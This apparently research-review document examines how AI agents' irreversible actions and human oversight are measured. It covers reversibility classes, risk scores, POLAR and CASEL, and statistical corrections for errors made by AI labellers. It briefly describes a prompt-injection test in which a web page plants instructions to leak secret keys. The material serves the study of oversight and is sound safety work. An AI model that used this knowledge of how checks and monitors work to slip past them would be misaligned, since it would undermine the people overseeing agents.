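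The 68% is based on 60 answers, so even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The researchers found many respondents through Berkeley events and their own professional networks, so the sample wasn't random. Each system also counts once, whether it has a few dozen users or a million. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

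A limit on steps is little evidence of what the person does when the agent stops. The kettle session has ten calls, so it would stay within a limit of ten even if an employee first looked at it after the refund had gone out. It is also unclear whether a step always corresponds to one tool call.

Pan and colleagues also found that 93% of the agents serve human users, and they suggest that this makes direct oversight possible. That is reasonable for the 52% that serve a company's own employees, who often know what the result should look like. It is less convincing for the 40% that serve outside customers, who can't see most of what the agent does.

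In the survey, 74% of respondents said they rely on people to evaluate their agents' output. This doesn't confirm Anthropic's 73%, and the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. The 74% comes from 31 answers about how teams check quality, and it could include teams in which an expert reads a sample of finished work.

### Why the figures don't form one series

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
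|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Tools published | November 2024 to February 2026 | 36% are action tools |
| Stein | Downloads, with each one counted as a use of every tool on the server | November 2024 to February 2026 | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% |
| Anthropic's API study | Tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 0.8% appear irreversible; 73% appear to have a human in the loop |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Requests to leave a sandbox | March 2026 | 99.1% approved |
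| Trębacz and colleagues | All actions by Codex inside OpenAI | 2026 | 99.93% effectively approved |
| Cursor | Actions that reach an automated reviewer | 2026 | About 4% blocked |
| Cursor | Chats in the automated-review mode | 2026 | About 7% have an interruption |
| Pan and colleagues | Survey answers about deployed systems | July to October 2025 | 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes |

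These results are not reliable evidence of a trend over time, such as a fall in supervision from late 2025 to spring 2026. Each row has a different denominator, and one change in how people use agents can raise some of the numbers and lower others.

Suppose a software company gives its coding agent a browser tool and tightens its sandbox on the same day. The new tool raises the share of action tools. The tighter sandbox leads to more permission requests, most of them harmless, so the approval rate may rise. If the agent spends the week editing files as before, the share of its calls that are irreversible stays the same. A chart that combined these measures would show a large shift, even though the agent's behavior had hardly changed.

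Researchers also can't easily convert one figure into another. To estimate calls from downloads, they would need to know how often agents use each tool after someone installs it. To estimate calls from survey answers, they would need to know how much work each system does. Only Stein's study follows the same measure over time, and it tracks which tools people install for their agents, not what the agents do with them.

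## How is the risk of an action classified?

Anthropic let Claude score the risk of each tool call without fixed criteria. Other researchers have written explicit rules, so that anyone can check why one action counts as riskier than another. The simplest rules depend only on which tool the agent uses. More complex ones also depend on the inputs of the call, the current state of the system or the likely harm from a mistake.

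### Fixed labels for tools

MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's developer attach short hints about what the tool does. A read-only hint means the tool changes nothing, a destructive hint means it may delete or overwrite something, and an open-world hint means it deals with outside systems or people. Software can check these hints before a call without knowing anything else about the call. But a careless or dishonest developer can set them wrongly, and the MCP specification warns against trusting hints from an untrusted source.

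The hints also don't show whether anyone can undo the action. To see how much this matters, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and gave each tool a reversibility class from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They then converted the hints to the same scale:

- A read-only tool is R0.
- Any other open-world tool is R4.
- A tool that stays within a closed system is R3 (hard to recover) if it is destructive and R1 (restorable) if it isn't.

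No combination of hints produces R2, the class for actions that someone can make up for at a known cost.

Waghmare and Sufi could compare the two classifications for 481 tools, and the classifications differed for 118 (24.5%). If software asks a person about anything rated R2 or higher, the difference matters for only 61 of these. For 41 of the 61, the software would ask only if it used the hints, and for the other 20, only if it used the registry. Ten of those 20 have read-only hints but are classified as irreversible in the registry.

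The hints may be right in these cases, because the registry is a draft written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 completed ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could repair a mistake and whether an outsider might already have seen it. One reviewer who is also a coauthor can't establish which ratings are right, but the result suggests that five written definitions still leave a lot of room for judgement.

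In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user first. Scrolling a page never is, so it runs immediately. Clicking a button may be irreversible, because it could open a menu or buy a plane ticket. For these actions, a language model reads the proposed action and the task history and decides whether the user must approve it.

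The model's instructions cover privacy, safety and effects on other people as well as irreversibility. The model must also require approval when it is unsure. The number of approval prompts would therefore be a poor estimate of the number of irreversible actions.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system in 24 adversarial scenarios, such as a web page with planted instructions to leak secret keys. None of the attacks worked under the default settings. But those settings also confined the agent to a sandbox, gave it a browser without saved logins and made it wait for approval of new plans. In one scenario the agent printed the computer's stored settings as asked, and it leaked no keys only because the sandbox contained none. The test supports using several safeguards together, but it doesn't measure how often the model or the labels are right.

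The team also watched 12 people use the system. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is reasonable because a cart is easy to empty. Several wanted the system to ask for approval before making payments.

### Graded weights

Three risk labels can't distinguish between actions with the same label. A graded weight gives each action a number, which software can combine with other information.

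Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use such weights to estimate what an insurer should charge for covering an agent's mistakes. Their method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting. Fixed rules then give the action five numbers: its irreversibility (α), how much it could affect (β), how uncertain it is (γ), how late it comes in the session (δ) and how clearly a loss could be traced to it (ε). The risk score of the action is

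*r* = α × (*w*₁σ(β) + *w*₂γ + *w*₃δ + *w*₄ε),

where the *w*s set the importance of each term and σ is a function that keeps very large values of β from dominating.

The risk score multiplies irreversibility (α) by the other factors, so any action with α = 0 scores zero. Xu and colleagues set α to 0 for read-only actions because these can't cause a loss that a customer could claim for. That seems to understate the risk, given the harm that disclosing a patient's record can do.

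The method scores a whole session by combining the average risk of all its actions with the average risk of its riskiest actions, so that a single deletion still counts.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents from a dataset called SWE-smith. They measured how well it ranked the runs by danger, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score, which is based on five carefully chosen numbers, reached 0.637. A simple statistical model given a list of the tools the agent had used, but not their order, did slightly better at 0.658, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their score because an insurer can explain it to a customer. That is a fair reason to use it, but it doesn't show that the score predicts harm well.

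Irreversibility was the most important of the five numbers. Removing it lowered a rank correlation from 0.948 to 0.751, while removing β or γ lowered it less.

In another test, experts accepted 295 of 300 of the method's loss labels without changes. The rules therefore look sensible to specialists, but no insurer yet has a record of claims against AI agents with which to check the predicted losses. Xu and colleagues also report that using the scores to decide when to review or sandbox an action cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% on 1,000 real coding runs, with losses calculated using the paper's own rules.

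### Searching for a way to undo the action

A weight for "cancel a booking" is the same whether or not the airline still has seats on the flight. POLAR, a method from Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead checks for a way back before the agent acts. It needs an up-to-date view of the system's data and a list, written by a person, of how the tools in that line of business relate to one another. The list uses five relations:

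| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool undoes the action exactly | *w* |
| Bounded reversal | The action can be undone while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool makes up for the action, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Consumption | The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| External side effect | The action reaches something outside the system | 0 |

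Here *w* is the list author's confidence in the entry, from just above 0 to 1. If the author is 95% confident that a cancellation makes up for a booking and sets the loss at 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. When undoing an action takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score among them. It blocks the call if it finds no complete set of steps for undoing the action or if the score is below 0.80.

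Unlike Xu's α, a high POLAR score means that an action is easy to undo, not that it is safe or that the user wanted it. POLAR never tests the undo, so if the author forgets that a tool notifies an outside company, POLAR can approve an irreversible call.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran six models in each setting, with 150 attempts per combination, and compared the results with those of the same agents without POLAR. The benchmark gives an agent a reward from 0 to 1 for completing the task correctly.

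POLAR raised the average reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline setting, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the two that had done best without POLAR got worse. In the shop setting, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, although customers may legitimately ask for such returns.

The airline gains may have little to do with the search for an undo path. In a test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except exact inverses. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Blocking nearly all changes seems to work about as well for a weak agent that often makes wrong ones. The benchmark also doesn't record whether a blocked call would have done harm, so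 we can't tell from these results how much harm POLAR prevents.

### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi's five classes also depend on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, but the software looks up the answer instead of searching for it.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Restoring a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
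| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act without authorisation |

Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a tool that isn't in the registry is R4. A rule can lower the class for a narrow, harmless kind of input. These rules are hard to write. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can still call a function that changes something.

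The company running the agent can also lower a tool's class by documenting a backup, unless the action discloses information to outsiders. The software doesn't make the backup or check that it works, so the reliability of the class depends on how accurately the company describes its own systems.

Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these descriptions on small, invented files and databases. In one test, an agent saved a change in Git, a common system for keeping earlier versions of files. The documented undo command restored everything in the ordinary case. But when the agent had saved the change while merging two versions, the command lost the record of the merge. When a colleague had saved something afterwards, the command removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place.

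Work done after the agent's action caused similar problems in other cases. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases where the colleague had made any. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. An action can therefore be reversible at first but not a few hours later, even though the tool and its inputs are the same.

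The researchers also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded benchmark runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could identify the action that served the attacker in 29 runs where an attack had succeeded. Asking before every change would have stopped 18 of these actions. The reversibility classes, combined with a rule that tracks whether the agent has already read data, would have stopped all 29. In the harmless runs, the two approaches would have required asking almost equally often (1,895 and 1,904 times).

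All 11 additional actions were counted only because the researchers treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web request can carry data out of the company. When they treated such visits as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18. They measured the improvement on old recordings, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

### Expected loss

Apart from Xu's insurance model, the methods so far take little account of how likely the agent is to be wrong. Expected loss accounts for this directly by multiplying the probability that a call is wrong by the cost if it is, so a 2% chance of losing £500 is an expected loss of £10.

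Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, use this product to choose how closely to check each call. CASEL estimates the probability of error from a confidence score, which it adjusts using past outcomes. It estimates the cost from the type of tool and the size of the action, such as the number of records or the amount of money. For each possible check, it then calculates

*J* = γ*pc* + λ*k* + μ*q*.

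Here *p* is the probability of error, *c* is how severe an error would be on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is the share of errors that the check would miss. The computation the check needs (*k*) and its burden on the user (*q*) are weighted by λ and μ. CASEL picks the check with the lowest total, and runs the call directly if no check is worth the computation and the burden on the user.

The checks CASEL can use depend on whether an action is reversible. It can try out a reversible change in a sandbox first, but it can't do that with an irreversible commitment, so it may send the commitment to a person instead.

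The chance of error is probably the hardest thing to estimate. An agent that has confused two customers may be very confident about refunding the wrong one. Past outcomes help only if the company records which calls were wrong and future calls resemble past ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL only in a simulation, with invented actions and error rates. They ran the simulation 20 times, with 120,000 actions each time, and gave the main methods the same computing budget. A sequence of 20 actions counted as harmful if at least one serious action went wrong.

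| How the method chose what to check | Harmful runs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of error | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Highest cost | 4.38% | 13.8% |
| Highest expected loss | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL without checks matched to reversibility | 15.53% | 0% |

Checking the actions that could do the most harm prevented the largest number of harmful runs, but this measure favours that method because it counts only serious errors. Total harm, which also includes small errors, was lower under CASEL and lowest under the simple expected-loss rule. CASEL's main advantage over that rule was that it made about 30% fewer requests to people.

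These results depend on how well the checks work. In their simulation, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a person who reviews an action misses 4% of errors and an automatic check misses 42%. If people missed many more errors, methods that rely on them would look worse. The simulation still suggests that a system shouldn't decide what to check from its own uncertainty alone, since a web search it is unsure about matters less than a bank transfer it is fairly confident about.

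### Reading the agent's code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside inspectors assess what an agent could do before anyone runs it by reading the code that connects the model to its tools. The researchers tested this method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents.

Three researchers used settings in each application's code to rate it as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, including the actions it could take and the environment it worked in. One such setting determines whether the agent asks a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Another determines whether code written by the agent runs in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer.

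Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions because they could run arbitrary code. Seven got the highest rating for human involvement, which means their agents never consulted the user.

The three researchers agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their kappa was only 0.30 for the actions an agent could take. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, so an inspector who checks only the standard settings can miss what the agent can do.

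The settings for human involvement can also be misleading. An agent set to ask a person for input after every step may continue without it after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also point out that one agent in an application can consult the user while several others work unattended.

Code inspection takes little effort and can't trigger a harmful action, but it rates the whole agent rather than each action. An agent that can run arbitrary code gets the same rating whether it mostly reads files or mostly deletes them.

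*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) also describes whole agents, but it includes a list of permitted and prohibited classes of action. Under the proposal, which is still a working draft, a bank would publish a profile stating which standard classes of action its agent may carry out, how independently it works, where it operates and what controls apply. Someone can then test whether the profile is true by checking, for example, whether the agent's login allows a class of action that the bank prohibits. Each profile covers one installation of an agent, because the same product is much less dangerous with read-only access in a test system than with full access to customers' accounts.

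### Three actions compared

The methods can disagree even about simple actions. Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent does three things:

- It edits a file of the shop's website, which is under version control, before the change goes live.
- It emails a customer about her refund.
- It deletes the customer database, which the shop backed up last night and which only its database engineer can restore.

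The table shows how five methods might classify them. The weights, probabilities and costs are invented for illustration.

| Method | Edit the file | Email the customer | Delete the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP hints, converted to classes | R1 or R3 | R4 | R3 |
| Graded weight (higher is harder to undo) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| POLAR (higher is easier to undo) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Reversibility class | R1 | R4 | R3 |
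| Expected loss | £1 | £2 | £30 |

The hints for the file edit depend on whether the developer marked the editing tool as destructive. They don't account for version control, so they can put the edit in the same class as deleting the database. Waghmare and Sufi's classification puts the edit in R1 if the agent can restore the earlier version itself.

The graded weight for the database is 1.00 because the rule is based on the deletion alone and doesn't account for the backup. POLAR can account for the backup if the person who wrote its list has entered the backup as compensation. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 20% for the orders placed since last night, the score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and POLAR blocks the deletion. If that person had put the loss at 10%, the score would be 0.855 and POLAR would allow the deletion.

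The deletion is R3 in the reversibility classes because the agent can't recover the data without the engineer's help. If the shop hadn't documented the backup, the software would have to treat the data as unrecoverable, which is R4.

The expected losses in the table are based on a 5% chance of a £20 mistake in the file, a 2% chance of a £100 mistake in the email and a 1% chance of a £3,000 mistake with the database. Without the backup, a wrong deletion might cost £200,000, which would raise the expected loss from £30 to £2,000.

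The email is the hardest of the three actions to undo according to POLAR and the reversibility classes, but its expected loss is much lower than the deletion's because an awkward apology does less harm than a day spent restoring customer records. Expected loss is more useful than reversibility classes for deciding which actions an employee should check, but less useful for counting irreversible actions.

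Code inspection wouldn't separate the three actions at all, since the same agent takes them.

### Where to draw the line

To report what share of actions are irreversible, an analyst has to choose a cut-off on a graded scale. Suppose a scale gives reading a weight of 0.00, sending an email 0.80 and permanent deletion 1.00. The email counts as irreversible if the category includes everything at or above 0.80, but not if the cut-off is 0.95.

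The choice of cut-off can change the share of calls classified as irreversible severalfold. Suppose that out of 1,000 calls, 950 read or edit files and have weights below 0.80, 40 send emails and have weights between 0.80 and 0.95, and 10 permanently delete something and have weights above 0.95. Then 5% of the calls count as irreversible with a cut-off of 0.80, but only 1% with a cut-off of 0.95.

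Kang and colleagues' results show a similar effect on a benchmark. For 996 decisions where POLAR had found at least one candidate way to undo the action, they counted how many had a candidate that met the required score. In the airline setting, raising the required score from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the share from 36.6% to 17.6%. In the shop setting, the share was 100% at both of those scores but fell to 48.9% at 0.90. In the telecoms setting, it was 98.7% at every cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95.

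The cut-off therefore matters more when more actions lie close to it. Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from a yes-or-no label, and its example of such an action is an email to a customer. A provider that counted only permanent destruction as irreversible could report a lower figure for the same traffic. The difference would be largest for customer-service agents, which send many emails but rarely delete databases.

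## How accurate are the published shares?

Anthropic's 0.8% could be wrong even if everyone agreed on which actions are irreversible. The sample is so large that the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.02 percentage points for the 0.8% and about 0.09 points for the 73% human-involvement rate. Even a sample of 10,000 calls would have put the 0.8% within about 0.2 points. Much larger errors can come from mistakes in Claude's labels, or from counting tool calls when the reader wants to know about whole tasks.

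### Correcting for wrong labels

A model that labels calls can miss irreversible ones and wrongly flag others. Its sensitivity is the share of irreversible calls that it labels irreversible. Its specificity is the share of all other calls that it correctly leaves unflagged, so a specificity of 99.5% means a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If θ is the true share of irreversible calls, the observed share is

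observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts the irreversible calls that the model finds, and the second counts its false alarms. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves the equation for the true share, which gives the standard correction:

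true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Anthropic's post describes some of Claude's labelling errors in words but gives no error rates, so all the rates in the following examples are assumptions. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%, an observed 0.8% becomes

(0.008 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.003 / 0.695 ≈ 0.43%.

If sensitivity is still 70% but specificity is 100%, the estimated true share is 0.008 / 0.70 ≈ 1.14%, well above the published 0.8%. Lowering specificity by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, reduces the estimate to about half the published figure.

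### Why rare actions are sensitive to false alarms

When almost all calls are reversible, even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags. Suppose 430 of 100,000 calls (0.43%) are irreversible. A labeller that catches 70% of them finds about 300. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 99,570 calls, that adds about 500 false alarms. The labeller would then put the irreversible share at about 0.8%, and more than 60% of the calls it flagged would be reversible.

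*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the share of flagged cases that are real, known as the positive predictive value:

sensitivity × θ / (sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)).

Only about 38% of the calls the labeller flagged as irreversible really were. If two thirds of all calls were irreversible, the same labeller would be right about more than 99% of the calls it flagged.

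The observed share of 0.8% limits how high Claude's false-alarm rate could have been. If Claude wrongly flagged 1% of reversible calls, it would flag about 1% of the sample even if no call in it was irreversible. So its false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.8%, assuming it flags irreversible calls more often than reversible ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction needs this assumption anyway. No similar argument limits how many irreversible calls Claude missed. The table shows the corrected share under different assumptions.

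| Assumed sensitivity | Specificity 99.2% | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 99.8% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.61% | 1.20% | 1.60% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.43% | 0.86% | 1.14% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.34% | 0.67% | 0.89% |

The most realistic part of the table is hard to identify. A tool called "send email" is easy to recognise, which suggests a high sensitivity. But a coding agent can run a script that publishes a file or deletes data, and the command may show only the script's name. False alarms are plausible too, for example when a deployer holds outgoing emails in a queue that Claude can't see. The published figure is reasonable evidence that irreversible calls are a small minority, but it isn't precise enough to show whether their share is closer to 0.4% or 1.5%.

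### Correcting the human-involvement rate

The 73% figure is less sensitive to small errors, but the errors may be larger. Since Claude sometimes saw a human who wasn't there but rarely missed one in Anthropic's manual check, its sensitivity is probably close to 100% and its specificity lower. If Claude never misses a human and has a specificity of 80%, the corrected rate is

(0.73 + 0.80 − 1) / (1 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.53 / 0.80 ≈ 66%.

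At a specificity of 60%, the true share of calls with a human involved is 0.33 / 0.60 = 55%. About 25% of the calls that Claude labelled as having a human then had none, compared with about 9% at a specificity of 80%. Anthropic's "sometimes" could describe either rate. The true share would fall to half only if Claude mistakenly saw a human in 46% of the calls without one, so the finding that most calls have some visible human involvement is fairly safe, though that involvement can be very slight.

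The published rates of human involvement are 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. If Claude's specificity was 80% for both, the corrected rates are about 84% and 59%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 25.

Claude may not have labelled simple and complex tasks equally accurately. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machines, human reviewers raised more false alarms on recordings that were hard to judge. The study corrected each group of recordings separately, assuming false-alarm rates of 5–10% for the clearer groups and 15–30% for the hardest one. The gap in Anthropic's data would disappear only if Claude had a false-alarm rate of about 61% on the simplest tasks and none on complex ones, so labelling errors could have changed the size of the gap but are unlikely to have created it.

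### How many calls someone would have to check

To use the correction, a provider has to measure the two error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a calibration set, a smaller group of examples that both people and the model have labelled. They estimate the variance of the corrected share as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)².

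Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the size of the full sample, *s*₁ is the sensitivity and *s*₀ the specificity. The calibration set contains *m*₁ examples that truly belong to the category and *m*₀ that don't.

With nearly a million calls, the first term is almost zero, so the precision depends on the calibration set. Suppose people check 1,000 reversible calls and 100 irreversible ones, and find the same error rates that lowered the estimate from 0.8% to 0.43%. The margin of error is then about 0.6 percentage points, so the true share could be from zero to about 1%. With 10,000 reversible calls, the margin falls to about 0.2 points. Checking more irreversible calls would hardly help, because θ² is small. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot first to decide how many calls of each type to check.

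Common categories need much less checking. In one example, the model puts 30% of cases in the category, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and about 200 checked cases are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), which happens when the model can barely distinguish supervised from unsupervised calls. If the model labels 60% of supervised calls and 50% of unsupervised ones as supervised, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share.

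The same paper describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the share that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it using the model's labels. Suppose people find a human in 64% of the calls in a random calibration set, and Claude finds one in 71% of the same calls and in 73% of the full sample. In the simplest version of the method, the estimate is 64 + (73 − 71) = 66%.

This method is sensible if the checked calls resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that when they don't, several existing alternatives can be biased, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased as long as the model's error rates are the same for the checked calls and the rest. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* also notes that the correction requires unbiased error rates "for the given application". That condition can easily fail.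 For example, rates measured on coding agents may be wrong for agents that moderate comments, because Claude is more likely to mistake a quoted message for an instruction there.

### When a labeller finds nothing

No correction can recover the true share from an observed share of zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate flagged no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Even if the gate never raises false alarms, correcting its result means dividing zero by its sensitivity (the fraction of real failures it catches), which still gives zero. A provider that reported 0% for a dangerous type of action would have the same problem.

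The gate's low catch rate came mostly from its design. A model reviewed 220 conversations and noted a suspected fault in 125, but the gate didn't use these notes and let every conversation pass. The model also had only three categories for its scores, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". A check of Claude's labels would therefore have to cover the categories Claude can choose from and how software counts its answers, as well as how well Claude understands a transcript.

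In another batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that reviewers found (22%). This figure can't be used as the sensitivity when correcting a share of conversations, because it is a share of problem types, and one type may occur in fifty conversations. The correction needs a sensitivity measured per conversation.

### Calls and sessions

Even when every label is correct, the share also depends on whether calls or sessions are counted. Suppose a company runs 16 sessions in a day. Eight are coding sessions with 120 calls each and no irreversible actions. The other eight are sales outreach sessions with five calls each, and one call in each session sends an email.

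| | Coding | Outreach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Tool calls | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Irreversible calls | 0 | 8 | 8 (0.8%) |
| Sessions with an irreversible call | 0 | 8 | 8 (50%) |

Only 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, but half the sessions contain an irreversible call. If all eight irreversible emails had come from one session, 0.8% of the calls would still be irreversible, but only 6% of the sessions would contain one.

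Counting sessions instead of calls can change the human-involvement rate just as much. If programmers supervise all the coding and nobody supervises the outreach, people supervise 96% of the calls but only 50% of the sessions.

*StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows how much a share can depend on whether it counts runs or individual calls. It measures hallucinated tool calls, which rest on a false assumption about the agent's environment. Of 4,398 recorded runs, 43.9% contained at least one such call. The affected runs averaged about five each, so assuming 50 calls per run, about 4% of all calls would be hallucinated. The 44% is more useful for deciding whether to trust a finished piece of work, and the 4% for designing a check that runs before each call.

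Even "one step" has several meanings. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of 665,453 steps by Claude and Codex agents, defines a step as one use of the model, a request as everything from a user's message to the agent's final response, and a session as a continuous trace of work that often spans several requests. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each user message leads to about ten actions, so the session has about 40 actions but only four user messages. If the user never looks at the screen between messages, the share of sessions, turns or calls counted as having a human in the loop could still be 100%.

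Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, but it may still be able to roughly estimate the share of sessions with an irreversible action. A tool call usually arrives with the conversation so far, so Claude could judge whether it is the session's first call and whether it is the session's first irreversible call. The estimate is the number of first irreversible calls in a random sample of calls, divided by the number of first calls in that sample. In the example above, this is 8 / 16 = 50%. The estimate would be wrong for deployers who cut old messages from the conversation or divide one job among several agents. Deployers could solve this by sending the same random number with every request in a session, which would reveal nothing about the content.

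Anthropic could also calculate the share of each customer's actions that are irreversible and publish the average across customers, so that a software company making millions of calls would count no more than a small shop. It already counts customers, since it drops clusters that come from too few of them.

### Test traffic

Anthropic's sample mixes real work with tests, so the 0.8% of calls labelled irreversible could be too high or too low for real use. If a tenth of the calls were tests and Claude labelled 3% of those irreversible, the share in real use would be (0.8% − 0.3%) / 0.9 ≈ 0.56%. If it labelled none of the tests irreversible, the share would be about 0.89%. The security tests probably make the average risk scores too high.

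Deployers know which of their agents are being tested and could mark those agents' requests as tests. Some would forget, and an attacker could mark real requests as tests to keep them out of the statistics. Anthropic could estimate how many unmarked tests Claude misses by adding its own tests to the sample and counting how many Claude recognises.

### Reviews and safeguards outside the transcript

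The 73% leaves out reviews that Claude can't see and includes cases where it wrongly detects a human, and these two errors could cancel out. If correcting the false detections lowers the rate to 66%, and people later review a fifth of the remaining 34%, the total is again about 73%. But the new total would measure something different, because it includes later reviews, which may come too late to stop anything.

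Hidden safeguards probably make the 80% too low as well, at least on Anthropic's broad definition. The share of irreversible actions could be too high or too low, because Claude may label a deletion irreversible when the deployer has a backup, or assume a backup that doesn't exist.

The deployers could supply this missing information. People who read the same transcripts as Claude could correct its misreadings, but they wouldn't have the information either. Anthropic could choose calls at random, show each deployer only its own, and ask whether the deployer could have undone the action and whether anyone checked it before or afterwards. Anthropic could then compare the yes-or-no answers with Claude's labels. However, companies with poor supervision might decline to take part, and others might exaggerate how much they check.

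METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a similar approach inside METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model estimated how long the tasks in coding transcripts would have taken a person. To check the model's estimates, four employees estimated the times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. A sample of 34 is far too small to measure the false-alarm rate for a rare action, but the employees knew what had happened, and nobody had to read a stranger's data.

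### Small clusters

Dropping small clusters probably doesn't affect the three headline shares, but it does leave some uses out of the published account of what agents do. If unusual uses tend to be riskier, the published clusters probably look somewhat safer than the full traffic, though no published figure shows whether unusual uses are riskier. Anthropic said in August that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies, which would leave out more uses.

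Anthropic could publish the total number of calls in the dropped clusters and the average risk score of those calls. A total from many customers wouldn't identify any of them, and readers would know whether the dropped clusters make up 1% of the traffic or 20%.

Anthropic advises against using clusters to measure how common something is, and recommends counting multiple-choice labels instead. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the software may merge small clusters that describe unrelated activities. When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. That test covered only the topics of conversations, so it doesn't show how accurate the labels are when they judge what an agent did.

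### Checks that use other data

Researchers can check some labels against automatic records without reading transcripts. Anthropic compared Claude's labels for Claude Code sessions with records of whether any lines of code changed. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code showed changes. This suggests that few of those labels were wrong, but it doesn't show how many code-changing sessions Claude labelled as something else. Anthropic could test the human-involvement label in the same way, because it can measure when Claude Code users approve actions or interrupt. The result might not apply to API customers whose agents have no individual user.

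Outsiders can also test Anthropic's methods on public data. Before outside researchers used Anthropic's tool on real conversations, Anthropic let them try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For tool calls, anyone could run Anthropic's classification prompts on the TraceLab data and compare the results with their own labels. But the TraceLab data comes from two coding agents, so it may contain few of the emails and payments that matter most for the irreversible share. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer.

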